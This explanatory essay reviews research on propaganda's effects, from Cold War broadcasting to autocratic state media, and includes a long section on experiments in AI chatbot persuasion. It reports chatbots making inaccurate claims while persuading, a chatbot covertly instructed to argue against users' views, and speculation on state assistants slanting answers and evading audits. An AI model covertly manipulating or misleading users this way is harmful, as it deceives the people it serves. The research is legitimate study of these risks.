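Other records show the same pattern. Within the Dresden district, counties without reception averaged about six new applications to emigrate per 1,000 residents each year, while counties with at least partial reception averaged fewer than three. In the town of Weissenberg, local party officials pleaded with the authorities to let residents keep an illegal satellite dish. The officials reported that people had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to emigrate.

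Dresden is only one district, and it may have differed from the others in unrecorded ways. Kern and Hainmueller got the same result from a 1984 survey when they replaced Dresden with Greifswald, a northern town with little reception, but only 167 of the respondents lived there. Reception was clearly not the only influence on emigration, since East Berlin, which had Western television, had the second-highest application rate of the eight districts in 1988.

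The contentment did not save the regime, which collapsed within a year of the survey. Western television does not seem to have hastened the collapse by carrying news of the protests. Kern later compared similar counties with and without reception, and the evidence did not support the common view that the broadcasts helped the 1989 protests spread, according to the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2011).

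### Audiences that watch but do not believe

China's state media have also tried to attract people with entertainment, but with less success. Zhang and Liu (2025), in *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, studied media accounts from 2009 to 2023 and found a sharp rise in propaganda that borrowed the style of entertainment. They also ran two large randomised experiments. The entertaining versions did not hold people's attention better, teach them more about politics or make them feel closer to the government, and they put off people who wanted serious news. East Germans enjoyed West German programmes for their own sake, whereas entertaining propaganda still carries a political message and may be a worse source of information.

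Propaganda seems to be more convincing when it is true. *Political context and citizen information* (2019) reports an online experiment in China in which propaganda had no effect on average internet users but persuaded well-informed ones when events confirmed it, including on the economy and the campaign against corruption. This fits the Bayesian example. Listeners learn nothing from praise alone when a station praises everyone, but someone who follows politics can check the particular claim and may find that the government deserves some credit.

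People also have some ability to detect falsehoods, even where the state dominates the media. Shirikov (2024) showed headlines to Russians who were active online. They believed 55% of the true stories and 33% of the false ones, and could tell true from false among pro-government stories too. A false story that a third of people believe may still be useful to a government. A study of several countries found that most people outside Russia do not believe Russian disinformation about the war in Ukraine, even if they regularly use social media (described in Becker, 2024, *Study shows impact of Russian social media campaigns less pronounced*).

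### Messages that convince only supporters

The average effect of a message can be small even when its effects on individuals are large, if some people move towards it and others away from it. This happened in Ukraine in 2014. Russian television signals crossed the border, but because of the terrain, only some Ukrainian towns and villages could receive them. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) compared how places with and without reception voted in that year's presidential and parliamentary elections, soon after Russia annexed Crimea. They also surveyed individual voters.

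On average, Russian television substantially increased the vote for pro-Russian candidates and parties, but it did so by persuading people in places that had supported such candidates before. Voters who were already hostile to Russia either did not respond or became less likely to vote for the pro-Russian side. The average effect was positive because most people in the border region had historically leaned towards Russia. Peisakhin and Rozenas found in their survey that the broadcasts had changed attitudes, so the effect was not only due to higher turnout among sympathisers.

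The same broadcast could therefore help a party in one district and harm it in another. If it raised the party's vote by ten points among sympathisers and lowered it by five among everyone else, the party would gain 5.5 points in a district where 70% of voters were sympathisers and lose half a point where only 30% were. A researcher who looked only at the second district might conclude that hardly anyone had paid attention, even though the broadcast had pushed the two groups of voters further apart.

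A broadcast like this may be worthwhile for a ruler with a loyal majority, even though it makes the minority angrier. It is a poor way to win over a hostile population.

### Messages that produce the opposite belief

Serbian public radio strengthened Croatian nationalism, although its programmes were meant for Serbs. Serbia and Croatia fought on opposite sides of a war from 1991 to 1995, and Serbian public stations kept promoting Serbian nationalism in the following decade. Croats understand the language, and some villages on their side of the border can receive the stations. For *Cross-border Media and Nationalism* (2012), DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues took a portable radio to 139 Croatian villages near the border and picked up Serbian public radio in 16.

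In Croatia's 2007 election, reception of Serbian radio added about 2.3 percentage points to the vote for extreme nationalist parties, whose vote share averaged about 7%. Villages with reception were also 35 to 40 percentage points more likely to have anti-Serb graffiti in the centre. Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no such effect. Many Croats apparently tuned in to the Serbian stations for the music, including singers they remembered from socialist Yugoslavia, and heard the politics along with it. Only 26% of people interviewed in villages with reception said they never listened.

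DellaVigna and colleagues put the persuasion rate at about 4%, which is low, and their estimate relies on interviews with just 70 people in nine villages. The effect on the vote is also uncertain because only 16 villages received the signal. A laboratory experiment gives some support. Eighty ethnic Croat students listened to Croatian radio alone or mixed with Serbian radio, and those who heard Serbian stations became more hostile to Serbs. Hostility rose more with the nationalist public stations than with a private Serbian station that was more neutral about Croats. This suggests that the students reacted to what the presenters said, not only to being reminded of a former enemy.

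These listeners did not necessarily disbelieve what they heard. A message gives people evidence about its sender as well as its subject, so they may have reasonably concluded that Serbian nationalism was still strong and that Croatia needed tougher politicians.

This can make praise backfire. In the first example, praise could never lower a viewer's opinion of the ruler, because television always praised a competent one. But suppose a competent ruler, who has achievements to point to, would commission a flattering poem only 30% of the time, and an incompetent one 60% of the time. A viewer who starts out thinking the ruler is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and then hears the poem, should put the chance of competence at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or 33%.

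In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, the political scientist Haifeng Huang tested the effect of a real poem of this kind. In April 2016, 598 Chinese internet users took part in an anonymous survey hosted in the United States. One group read a state news editor's poem adoring Xi Jinping, accompanied by a photograph of a slogan declaring state television's absolute loyalty to the Party. A second group read a fierce state media attack on Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had criticised Xi's demands on the media. A third read a report that 95% of overseas viewers were satisfied with the state's New Year television gala, which Chinese internet users had widely mocked. A control group read nothing.

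Huang then asked five questions on topics such as the state of the country, the government's responsiveness and whether the respondent would like to move abroad. On average, the messages made answers about four points less favourable on a scale of 0 to 100. The poem and photograph lowered the score by about six points and the attack on Ren by four. The gala report, the blandest of the three, had no clear effect. No group became more favourable after reading the messages, including participants who had said beforehand that China needed a strong government.

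Huang argues that approval fell because crude messages remind people how absurd their political system is and provoke them to argue back. The participants were younger and better educated than most Chinese people, and Huang questioned them right after they read a single message, so the loss of approval may not last or apply to everyone. But many had probably seen the messages before, which would make the measured effect smaller. The same messages made people less willing to protest, so a government might consider them worth using despite the lost approval.

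### Are people hard to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, author of *Not Born Yesterday*, argues that people are much less gullible than the usual stories about propaganda suggest. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, the psychologist Stafford summarises Mercier's argument that propaganda encourages people to express what they already believe, helps them coordinate with others who believe it, and shows them what the government finds acceptable. Apart from these effects, Mercier sees no good evidence that propaganda has ever persuaded anyone.

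Much of the historical evidence fits this view. RTLM seems to have influenced the militias by coordinating them and giving them permission to act, and many people who joined the Nazi Party in 1933 may have done so to help their careers. If the estimated persuasion rate for Hitler's first radio campaign is right, about nine in ten listeners who were not already going to vote for the Nazis still did not.

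Experiments that ask people whether they agree with something they have just read are poor evidence against Mercier. Stafford points out that people with no strong view may reasonably say a claim might be true after reading that it is. This objection does not apply to Huang's results, because participants' views moved away from what they had read.

Still, propaganda does persuade some people. Radio changed votes in Germany, the Chinese curriculum changed students' opinions, and Peisakhin and Rozenas found changed attitudes in Ukraine. The hardest case for Mercier is that of the Germans who grew up under Nazism, who were still more likely than other Germans to be anti-Semitic half a century after the regime fell.

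Someone who shares Mercier's view could reply that most of these people were already inclined to agree. A similar argument appears in the comments on an essay about propaganda in the online magazine *Persuasion*. A reader objected that most Americans had believed false reports in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The essay's author answered that people already suspected Saddam Hussein of wanting such weapons, that many were glad of a reason for war, and that *The New York Times* was usually reliable.

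That plausibly explains why people believed the reports, but they still came to believe something false. The argument is also too easy to make afterwards, because almost any belief people adopt can be described as one they were ready for. Testing it requires measuring people's leanings before the message arrives, as Peisakhin and Rozenas did with past election results. Their findings support a narrower version of Mercier's claim, in which propaganda does change minds but mostly in the direction people already lean. The clearest exception is schooling, which reaches people whose opinions are still forming.

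Skepticism does not necessarily make people harder to govern. The Russians in Shirikov's study believed stories critical of the government much less often than neutral or pro-government ones. Someone who has heard the official version for years may find an accurate report of official corruption implausible and reject it for the same reasons that people elsewhere reject propaganda.

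## What AI changes about persuasion

Unlike a radio broadcast, a chatbot can respond to each person's doubts, and it can do so for millions of people at once. In experiments with well over 100,000 people since 2024, a few minutes of conversation with a chatbot typically moved political opinions by several percentage points, more than political advertising usually does. But researchers recruited the participants and paid most of them to have the conversation, while a government would have to find its own audience. A long trial under more ordinary conditions also found a much smaller effect.

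### The first large experiments

Goldstein and colleagues (2024) found that propaganda articles written by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, persuaded American readers almost as well as real propaganda did. The readers could not argue with the model, which was primitive by current standards.

Two larger studies of conversations appeared in December 2025. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, before and after talking to one of 19 AI models. The models argued for the statement, except in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average and raised agreement by 9.4 points, or by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at first. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect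 remained among people who had talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in the computing power used in training added only about 1.6 points. Later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size but with different later training differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. Giving the chatbots personal data, such as a participant's age, party and reasons for an opinion, added less than half a point.

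The best predictor of a chatbot's persuasiveness was the number of factual claims it made. Telling it to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive, while prompts based on moral appeals did worse than the simple instruction. Asking for facts also made the claims less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when the prompt asked for information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move people by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product, since one model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

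The other study, by Lin and colleagues, randomly assigned voters before three national elections to a chatbot supporting one side or the other and measured how far their opinions moved. The models behind the chatbots included GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek. In the 2024 American presidential race, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points the other way, according to Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026). In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposing voters was about 10 points. Roughly one in ten Canadians and Poles changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 Americans, according to David Rand, a senior author of both studies, in The Star's *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

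Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the American effect remained after a month. As in the British study, chatbots that could not use facts were much less persuasive. Chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest effect was on some 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and that people who knew little about politics were swayed most.

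### Newer models, expert humans and political action

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on two American policy questions. In the first survey, chatbots raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

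The same experiments cast some doubt on the importance of facts. Chen and colleagues used the prompt that had worked best in Britain and found no overall gain in persuasion. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 points to 11. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, but those that suggested an action, such as calling a representative, were much more persuasive.

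The number of claims did matter when AI competed with people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, paid them to prepare and offered cash prizes. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

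Whether listeners thought a speaker had lied had almost nothing to do with how often the speaker made inaccurate claims. Among people the researchers contacted again, usually about ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4.

Getting people to act is a different task from changing their minds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which chatbots asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second experiment, this raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and the fact-heavy approach was the least effective of eight at getting people to sign.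 The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among people who had not. Signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk in Britain, so the result is weak evidence about riskier acts. Still, a ruler with many passive supporters might gain more by prompting them to act than by trying to convert opponents.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Immediate effect | Later effect |
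|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy opinions (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | 76,977 in the UK | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points | 36–42% of it after a month |
| Elections (Lin and colleagues, 2025) | About 2,300 in the US, 1,530 in Canada, 2,118 in Poland | Answers before the conversation | 1.5 to 3.9 points in the US, about 10 elsewhere | About a third after a month in the US |
| Seven newer models (Chen and colleagues, 2026) | 19,145, on American issues | Mostly an unrelated video | About 12 to 20 points | Measured at once only |
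| AI against human experts (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 4,055, on British issues | Non-political chat | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after about ten months |
| Petition signing (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 14,779 in the UK | Non-political chat | 12.8 and 19.7 points | One-off action |

The third and fifth rows show changes in the share of people who took a side or signed, while the other rows show shifts on a 100-point scale, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

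### From an experiment to a population

An effect on people who have had a conversation is not an effect on a country. A rough estimate for the country is

population effect = experimental effect × share reached × share who keep listening × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose the government of a country with 50 million adults wants to increase support for a policy before a referendum. Assume a full conversation with a chatbot wins over 10 in every 100 people, the chatbot reaches 40% of adults, 10% of those stay for the whole conversation, and 40% of the effect lasts until the vote a month later. Support then rises by 10 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.16 percentage points, or 80,000 people. That could decide a very close vote but would not rescue an unpopular government.

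The first and last assumptions are close to the experimental results. The assumed reach is generous. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports that between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on how pollsters ask, and *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (McQue, 2026) reports that only about half use chatbots at all. The share who keep listening is a guess, and it affects the result most. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would raise its effect from 0.16 points to 0.32. If instead everyone it reached stayed to the end, the effect would be 1.6 points.

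*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary chatbot use. In the study, 3,160 American voters used a chatbot built to resemble commercial ones for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some participants' chatbots received hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants kept an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

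Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which could have been chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the effect of the hidden persuasion was just detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

The chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the targeted users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. But users who did receive at least one argument changed their views only about a fifth as much as those in the open conversation. A typical hidden argument was 54 words long, compared with 212 words in the open chat. The simple calculation therefore overstates the effect of covert persuasion, because a message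 that must go unnoticed is also weaker.

### Whether real campaigns have worked

Some campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections experimented with AI that texts with voters, mostly to hear from them and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations also hold such conversations.

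None of this shows that recipients changed their minds. Operators can count messages and replies, but measuring persuasion requires a comparison with similar people who were not targeted. Researchers studying radio could find such people where hills blocked the signal, but terrain doesn't limit online messages in the same way, and whoever runs a secret campaign has no reason to publish a list of targets. Support could rise after a campaign for many other reasons, and a small effect could go undetected.

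Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 Grok began raising a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. This known case of interference is a poor test of what a subtler effort might achieve because it was so blatant. Their own experiment is better evidence, although it concerned only one policy in one country.

### What AI has made easy

Propagandists used to have to pay staff to write messages and hold conversations, which limited how much they could do. AI has nearly eliminated that cost, but getting people's attention still costs money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla et al., 2025) estimates that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The estimate is for an older model, and better models should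 lower it, but free text alone will not bring it close to zero. A state that already owns the media channels pays less to reach people.

AI also makes language a smaller obstacle. A government that wanted to address a minority or a foreign public once needed fluent writers and presenters who understood local politics. The chatbots in Lin and colleagues' study shifted Polish voters' views about as much as Canadian voters'.

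The largest change is that a chatbot can respond to the objection a particular person has just raised, whereas a speech has to suit everyone. In the British experiments of 2025, talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but the British study was far larger and used some newer models.

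Tailoring has also become easy, but it seems to achieve less than many people feared. Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from it, and the British study found a gain of less than half a point. Commercial chatbots may even tailor their answers in a way that makes conversion harder. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users ask the same questions with and without the chatbot's memory of them. With memory on, the answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party, which a propagandist trying to win over opponents would need to reverse.

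### What may still limit it

Most people give politics little attention, and chatbots have not changed that. In the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterms, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. People who do raise politics are probably the most interested in it, and often the hardest to persuade.

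Distrust still gives people some protection against AI persuasion. Participants in both of the December 2025 studies knew they were talking to AI and changed their opinions anyway, so a label alone offers little protection. Suspecting that the AI has an agenda helps more. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some participants that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may select their facts. The warning reduced the chatbots' persuasive effect by 48%. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), telling people that the AI was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 23% to 28%.

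About half or more of the effect remained after these warnings. People who have heard slanted state news all their lives may discount a state chatbot more heavily than Americans who have just read a short notice. They would then be like the television viewer who learns nothing from a station's praise because it praises every ruler. But a chatbot gives reasons as well as praise, and people can find a reason convincing regardless of who gives it.

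The evidence on firm beliefs has changed more. Radio and television often moved people who already leaned towards the message and repelled others. But in the experiment with debaters, 48% of the people who initially opposed a statement supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans. Opponents have further to move, which may exaggerate the difference, but the average effect shows no sign of a general backlash. Still, the effects were much smaller for Trump and Harris, about whom most Americans had made up their minds, than for a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, and opinions of a long-serving ruler are more like opinions of those candidates.

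AI should still have limited power to persuade people about things they can see for themselves, such as the price of bread. But the participants could not spot false claims, which suggests that direct experience gives people little protection against being misled about foreign events, national statistics and the causes of a hardship. Older propaganda also worked best on these subjects.

The experiments largely left out rival messages. One chatbot argued one side, and researchers measured the effect before anyone else could reply. In an open election both parties can use AI, and their efforts may partly cancel out. German radio in 1933 and Russian television in 1999 show how a government can gain by keeping its rivals off the air, and better chatbots don't prevent a government from doing that.

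These experiments took place in Britain, the United States, Canada and Poland, all democracies, and the results may not carry over to an autocracy. Participants there who thought that the police might read their answers could pretend to agree with a pro-government chatbot, which would inflate its measured effect. They might also say as little as possible, which would reduce the effect by leaving the chatbot no objections to answer. A fair test would have to use list experiments or observe behaviour, as the better studies of older propaganda did.

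### How the remaining limits could weaken

Distrust of propaganda depends on knowing its source, which a government could hide by placing its arguments in an apparently independent chatbot, or in several that seem to agree. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, users whose chatbot had hidden instructions were only slightly more inclined to say that it was trying to persuade them, a difference of 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They trusted it as much as other users trusted theirs and used it about as often. They were a little less willing to keep using it, which might worry a company with competitors but not a state monopoly. However, the hidden arguments were very mild, and a government that used stronger ones would risk exposure.

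AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance, might get the attention of people who would otherwise ignore a message. A companion could bring up economics without being asked, return to the subject for months, remember which arguments had worked, and draw on the user's affection.

Repetition could also offset fading. Suppose each monthly conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the accumulated effect survives until the next. The total would level off at about 17 points just after each conversation, falling to about 7 before the next one adds 10 again. This assumes the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful. In the eight-week trial, the effect did not grow, and users whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to argue did not change their views more than others did. But that chatbot was a work tool making brief remarks, so the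 result may not hold for a trusted companion.

A state-approved assistant that is most people's main source of information would weaken several limits on persuasion. People would need it for work, school and dealings with officials, so avoiding it would be harder than turning off the television news. If it reached 80% of adults, half of them stayed for a full political conversation, and the other assumptions in the referendum example stayed the same, support would rise by 1.6 points instead of 0.16, even if the model were no more persuasive.

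The assistant's greater power might lie in answering ordinary questions. Someone who asks why a factory closed, or what happened at a protest, is not expecting an argument and may have nothing to compare the answer with. The government could shape those answers through the assistant's instructions or training data, and could leave out facts rather than invent them. Velez and colleagues point out that independent auditors can detect covert slant by repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions. But a government that licensed the assistant could ban both these audits and the assistant's foreign competitors. Children would be the most exposed, because they might use the assistant throughout their schooling and read the same account in their textbooks.

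Even so, users would know who had approved the assistant. If it denied a shortage they could see in the shops, they would learn not to trust it on that subject. But they might keep using it for everything else, as Russians kept reading state news sites whose slant they disliked. They might also keep accepting its answers about matters they could not check.

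## Propaganda that deters without convincing

A government can benefit from propaganda that nobody believes. Such propaganda may still leave people thinking that the government is too strong to oppose, or that their neighbours support it. Either way, they become less likely to protest, even though they think no better of the government. Distrust of the source makes propaganda less persuasive but does little to weaken these effects.

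### How dull propaganda can show strength

Trajan's Column in Rome carries 184 carved scenes of the emperor's conquest of Dacia, most of them too high for anyone on the ground to make out. The historian Paul Veyne argued that the Romans did not need to read them, because the column displayed Trajan's power just by standing there. *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), a post on the blog Abandoned Footnotes, compares Veyne's argument with one that Haifeng Huang made about modern dictatorships in an article of the same name.

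In Huang's account, citizens cannot directly see how many officials would obey the government in a crisis, but they can see how much propaganda it produces. Filling every channel with praise takes money and obedient staff, which a weak government lacks. People who see a lot of propaganda therefore infer that the government is strong, and those who would have protested against a weak one stay home.

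Suppose, with invented numbers, that looking strong is worth 100 to any government because it prevents protests. A unit of propaganda, say a week of compulsory slogans, costs a strong government 1. It costs a weak government 4, because officials who doubt that the government will last want bribes. The weak government will not produce more than 25 units, since any more would cost more than they are worth, while the strong one can afford up to 100. If the strong government produces 30, the weak one will not copy it, and citizens can tell them apart. In general, if V is the value of looking strong and c is the cost of a unit, the signal works at any volume q for which

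V / c(weak) < q ≤ V / c(strong)

This deterrence does not depend on whether anyone believes the slogans. Henderson writes in *The True Purpose of Propaganda* that Huang even considers their dullness useful, because a large audience for an entertaining programme might show only that people enjoyed it. Chinese people often ridicule the state's main television news bulletin, but the government still broadcasts it nationwide at seven every evening.

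### Tests of the theory

Huang first tested the theory on students at a Chinese university, who had to take political education courses. Only 8.0% said they studied for the courses even somewhat actively. Students who remembered more of the official content were no more satisfied with the government, but were more likely to consider it strong and less willing to express dissent.

The students who remembered more may have differed in other ways. The blog post suggested that more able students might judge the government's strength more accurately. A reply signed "HF", presumably from Huang, pointed out that the study had adjusted for academic standing. But cautious students might still both learn the official line more carefully and stay out of trouble.

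Huang's 2016 experiment avoided this problem by assigning messages at random. The crude messages that lowered approval of the government also lowered willingness to protest, by an average of 6.9 points on a 100-point scale. The attack on the property tycoon lowered it by 8.4 points, the poem adoring Xi Jinping by 6.7 and the report on the New Year gala by 5.9, although the last two figures could more easily be due to chance. Lower approval should have made people more willing to protest, so something else must have held them back.

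Huang attributes the drop to a reminder of the state's power, but did not ask participants how strong they thought the government was. The messages may instead have made them more nervous about admitting in a survey that they might protest. *A Warning from Above* (Trinh and Truong, 2025) came closer to testing the mechanism in an experiment with 950 Vietnamese respondents. Propaganda against protests seemed to reduce support for them mainly by changing beliefs about the government's willingness and ability to punish people, less by discrediting the protesters.

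Deterrence also depends on the political situation. *The dark logic of visual strongman propaganda*, by Lutscher, Dræge and colleagues, reports experiments with images and videos that projected a government's power. In Venezuela in 2020 and Türkiye in 2022, these made the government's opponents six to seven percentage points less likely to say they would join a protest. During Türkiye's 2023 election campaign, the effect disappeared. In the United States, during the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, such images made opponents more willing to protest.

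This suggests that the deterrent may fail when a ruler most needs it. Opponents who see large crowds on their own side have better evidence of the government's strength than a video gives them. But during the Turkish campaign, the videos made core supporters more willing to join pro-government demonstrations.

### Ritual praise in Syria

In Syria under Hafez al-Assad, who ruled for thirty years, newspapers praised the president as a "gallant knight" and the country's "premier pharmacist". According to the publisher's account of *Ambiguities of Domination*, by the political scientist Lisa Wedeen, neither most Syrians nor the people who wrote this praise believed it. In *Acting 'As If'* (2003), Wedeen argues that the regime wanted people to behave as if they believed the praise and did not much care whether they actually did.

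During fieldwork, Wedeen heard about an officer who visited a regiment and ordered the soldiers to recount their dreams from the night before. One reported seeing the leader's image in the sky and climbing ladders of fire to kiss it. Another had dreamed that the leader crushed the sun and then lit up the heavens.

Probably nobody present believed these dreams were real. But every soldier saw that the officer could make the others talk like this, and had to do the same in front of them. A ritual like this demonstrates more power than a poster does, because the government has to make particular people humiliate themselves rather than just pay for printing. It also hides who is discontented, since believers and frightened people recite the same lines.

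Wedeen notes that Syrians also used the symbols of the cult to undermine the regime. A phrase that everyone has to repeat is easy to repeat sarcastically. Her observations also can't establish how much obedience the cult itself produced, because Syrians had reason to fear the security services as well.

### When rulers choose absurdity

In *Propaganda in Autocracies* (2023), Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter, who also worked on the Chinese list experiments described earlier, argue that whether an autocrat tries to look all-powerful depends on elections. A ruler who could lose an election, even an unfair one, needs some real support, so state newspapers must admit some failures to get readers to believe the rest. Carter and Carter call this "honest propaganda".

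A ruler who can rely on force does not need to persuade citizens and may prefer claims that everyone knows to be false. Making people consume these claims turns the ruler's capacity for repression into common knowledge, as Carter and Carter put it in Political Communication's *Awardee Interview* (2024). Each citizen knows that the government can punish dissent and that everyone else knows it too.

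To test this, Carter and Carter collected over eight million articles from state-run newspapers in 59 countries. Their earlier essay, *Propaganda and Electoral Constraints in Autocracies* (2018), explains the method. Software found each mention of the ruler or ruling party, took the ten words on either side, and subtracted the number of negative words from the positive ones. For comparison, they measured how much more favourably Fox News covers Republicans than Democrats. State newspapers were about as biased as Fox News where elections constrained the ruler. They were roughly four times as biased where nothing constrained the ruler, according to the book's chapter *The Politics of Pro-regime Propaganda*.

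Gabon and China illustrate the pattern. After the Cold War, Western governments attached political conditions to aid, and Gabon's president, Omar Bongo, legalised rival parties. Gabon's state propaganda became far more moderate during 1990. The Chinese government faced less pressure. Its propaganda became more flattering after the protests of 1989, and coverage of the leader returned to Cultural Revolution levels just after Xi abolished presidential term limits in 2018. A ruler can also use both approaches at once, as in Cameroon, where the main state newspaper tries to persuade French-speaking readers, whom the president favours, and threatens English-speaking ones.

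In a 2024 review of the book, Huang questions whether elections cause the difference. A ruler's power may determine both how much elections matter and how absurd the newspapers can be. Gabon's opposition controlled the streets by 1990, which may have forced Bongo both to concede elections and to moderate the propaganda. If Huang is right, persuading a powerful ruler to hold elections would not by itself make state newspapers more credible.

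Carter and Carter also tested whether praise prevents protest. *Propaganda and Protest in Autocracies* (2021) reports that in 30 countries, a one-standard-deviation increase in pro-government coverage reduced the odds of a protest the next day by 15%. A 20% chance of protest, for example, would fall to 17.5%. Half the effect disappeared within five to ten days, and very little remained after a month. The book's chapter *Propaganda and Protest*, which uses the larger dataset, reports a 10% reduction in the odds after a spike in propaganda.

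Huang finds it a little surprising that newspapers could work so quickly. The book also credits the *Workers' Daily*, which few Chinese people read, with reducing protests in the eastern provinces. Governments may choose to print more praise on days when they also put more police on the streets, which could itself reduce protests. Carter and Carter used several statistical methods to deal with such problems, but their evidence that newspapers reduce protest is still weaker than a randomised experiment would provide.

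### What people think others believe

Someone who finds propaganda ridiculous cannot be sure that other people do. If they think their neighbours believe it, they will expect few others to protest, and perhaps never enough for them to join. In principle, this could happen throughout a country where nobody believes the propaganda.

Huang and Cruz (2022) tested the idea on 895 Chinese internet users. Some saw one of four pieces of state media, such as a polished video about China's achievements or an article calling China the world's largest democracy. All participants then answered questions about the government and guessed how an average person would answer. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the propaganda raised participants' own support for the government by 3.9 percentage points and their estimate of other people's support by 9.2. It did not change their own view of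 the government's ability to keep order, but they thought it would raise other people's view by 6.7 points.

Participants also expected others to be less willing to protest, but their own willingness did not change overall. Huang and Cruz think two effects cancelled out. Their statistical analysis suggests that this expectation made participants less willing to protest, while two of the messages also made them more willing, perhaps because praise of China's greatness made injustice at home harder to accept.

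Separating the effects this way assumes that nothing else influenced both answers, and participants reported their own willingness before they guessed at other people's. The experiment is good evidence that propaganda changes beliefs about other people, but weaker evidence that these beliefs deter anyone from protesting. It is also some evidence against the signalling theory, since none of the messages made participants themselves think the government was better able to keep order. That may be because most of the messages were less crude than the poem about Xi.

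Expecting a crowd can discourage people from joining it. Before a protest in Hong Kong, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues asked people how many others they thought would attend, then told a random subset what others were planning. Those who learned that more people planned to go than they had expected became less likely to go themselves, perhaps because they felt the protest could succeed without them. Hong Kong tolerated large marches at the time, and large numbers should matter more to protesters where a small protest is likely to end in arrests. Still, a government that makes its opponents feel outnumbered may spur some of them to act.

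### Praise addressed to superiors

Officials write some propaganda mainly for their superiors. The slogan in Huang's 2016 experiment declared state television's absolute loyalty to the Party and ended with a request for inspection. Staff displayed it when Xi visited, and the poem was an editor's tribute to the same tour. Both may have pleased Xi, the reader who mattered to their writers, whatever the public thought.

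According to Huang and Chen, officials can use this upward propaganda to show loyalty and competence, and their superiors can use it to monitor them. A leader cannot know what a provincial governor thinks, but can see how quickly the governor organises a study campaign and how many people attend. Extravagant praise may be especially useful, because an official who has published embarrassing praise of one leader will find it harder to defect to a rival.

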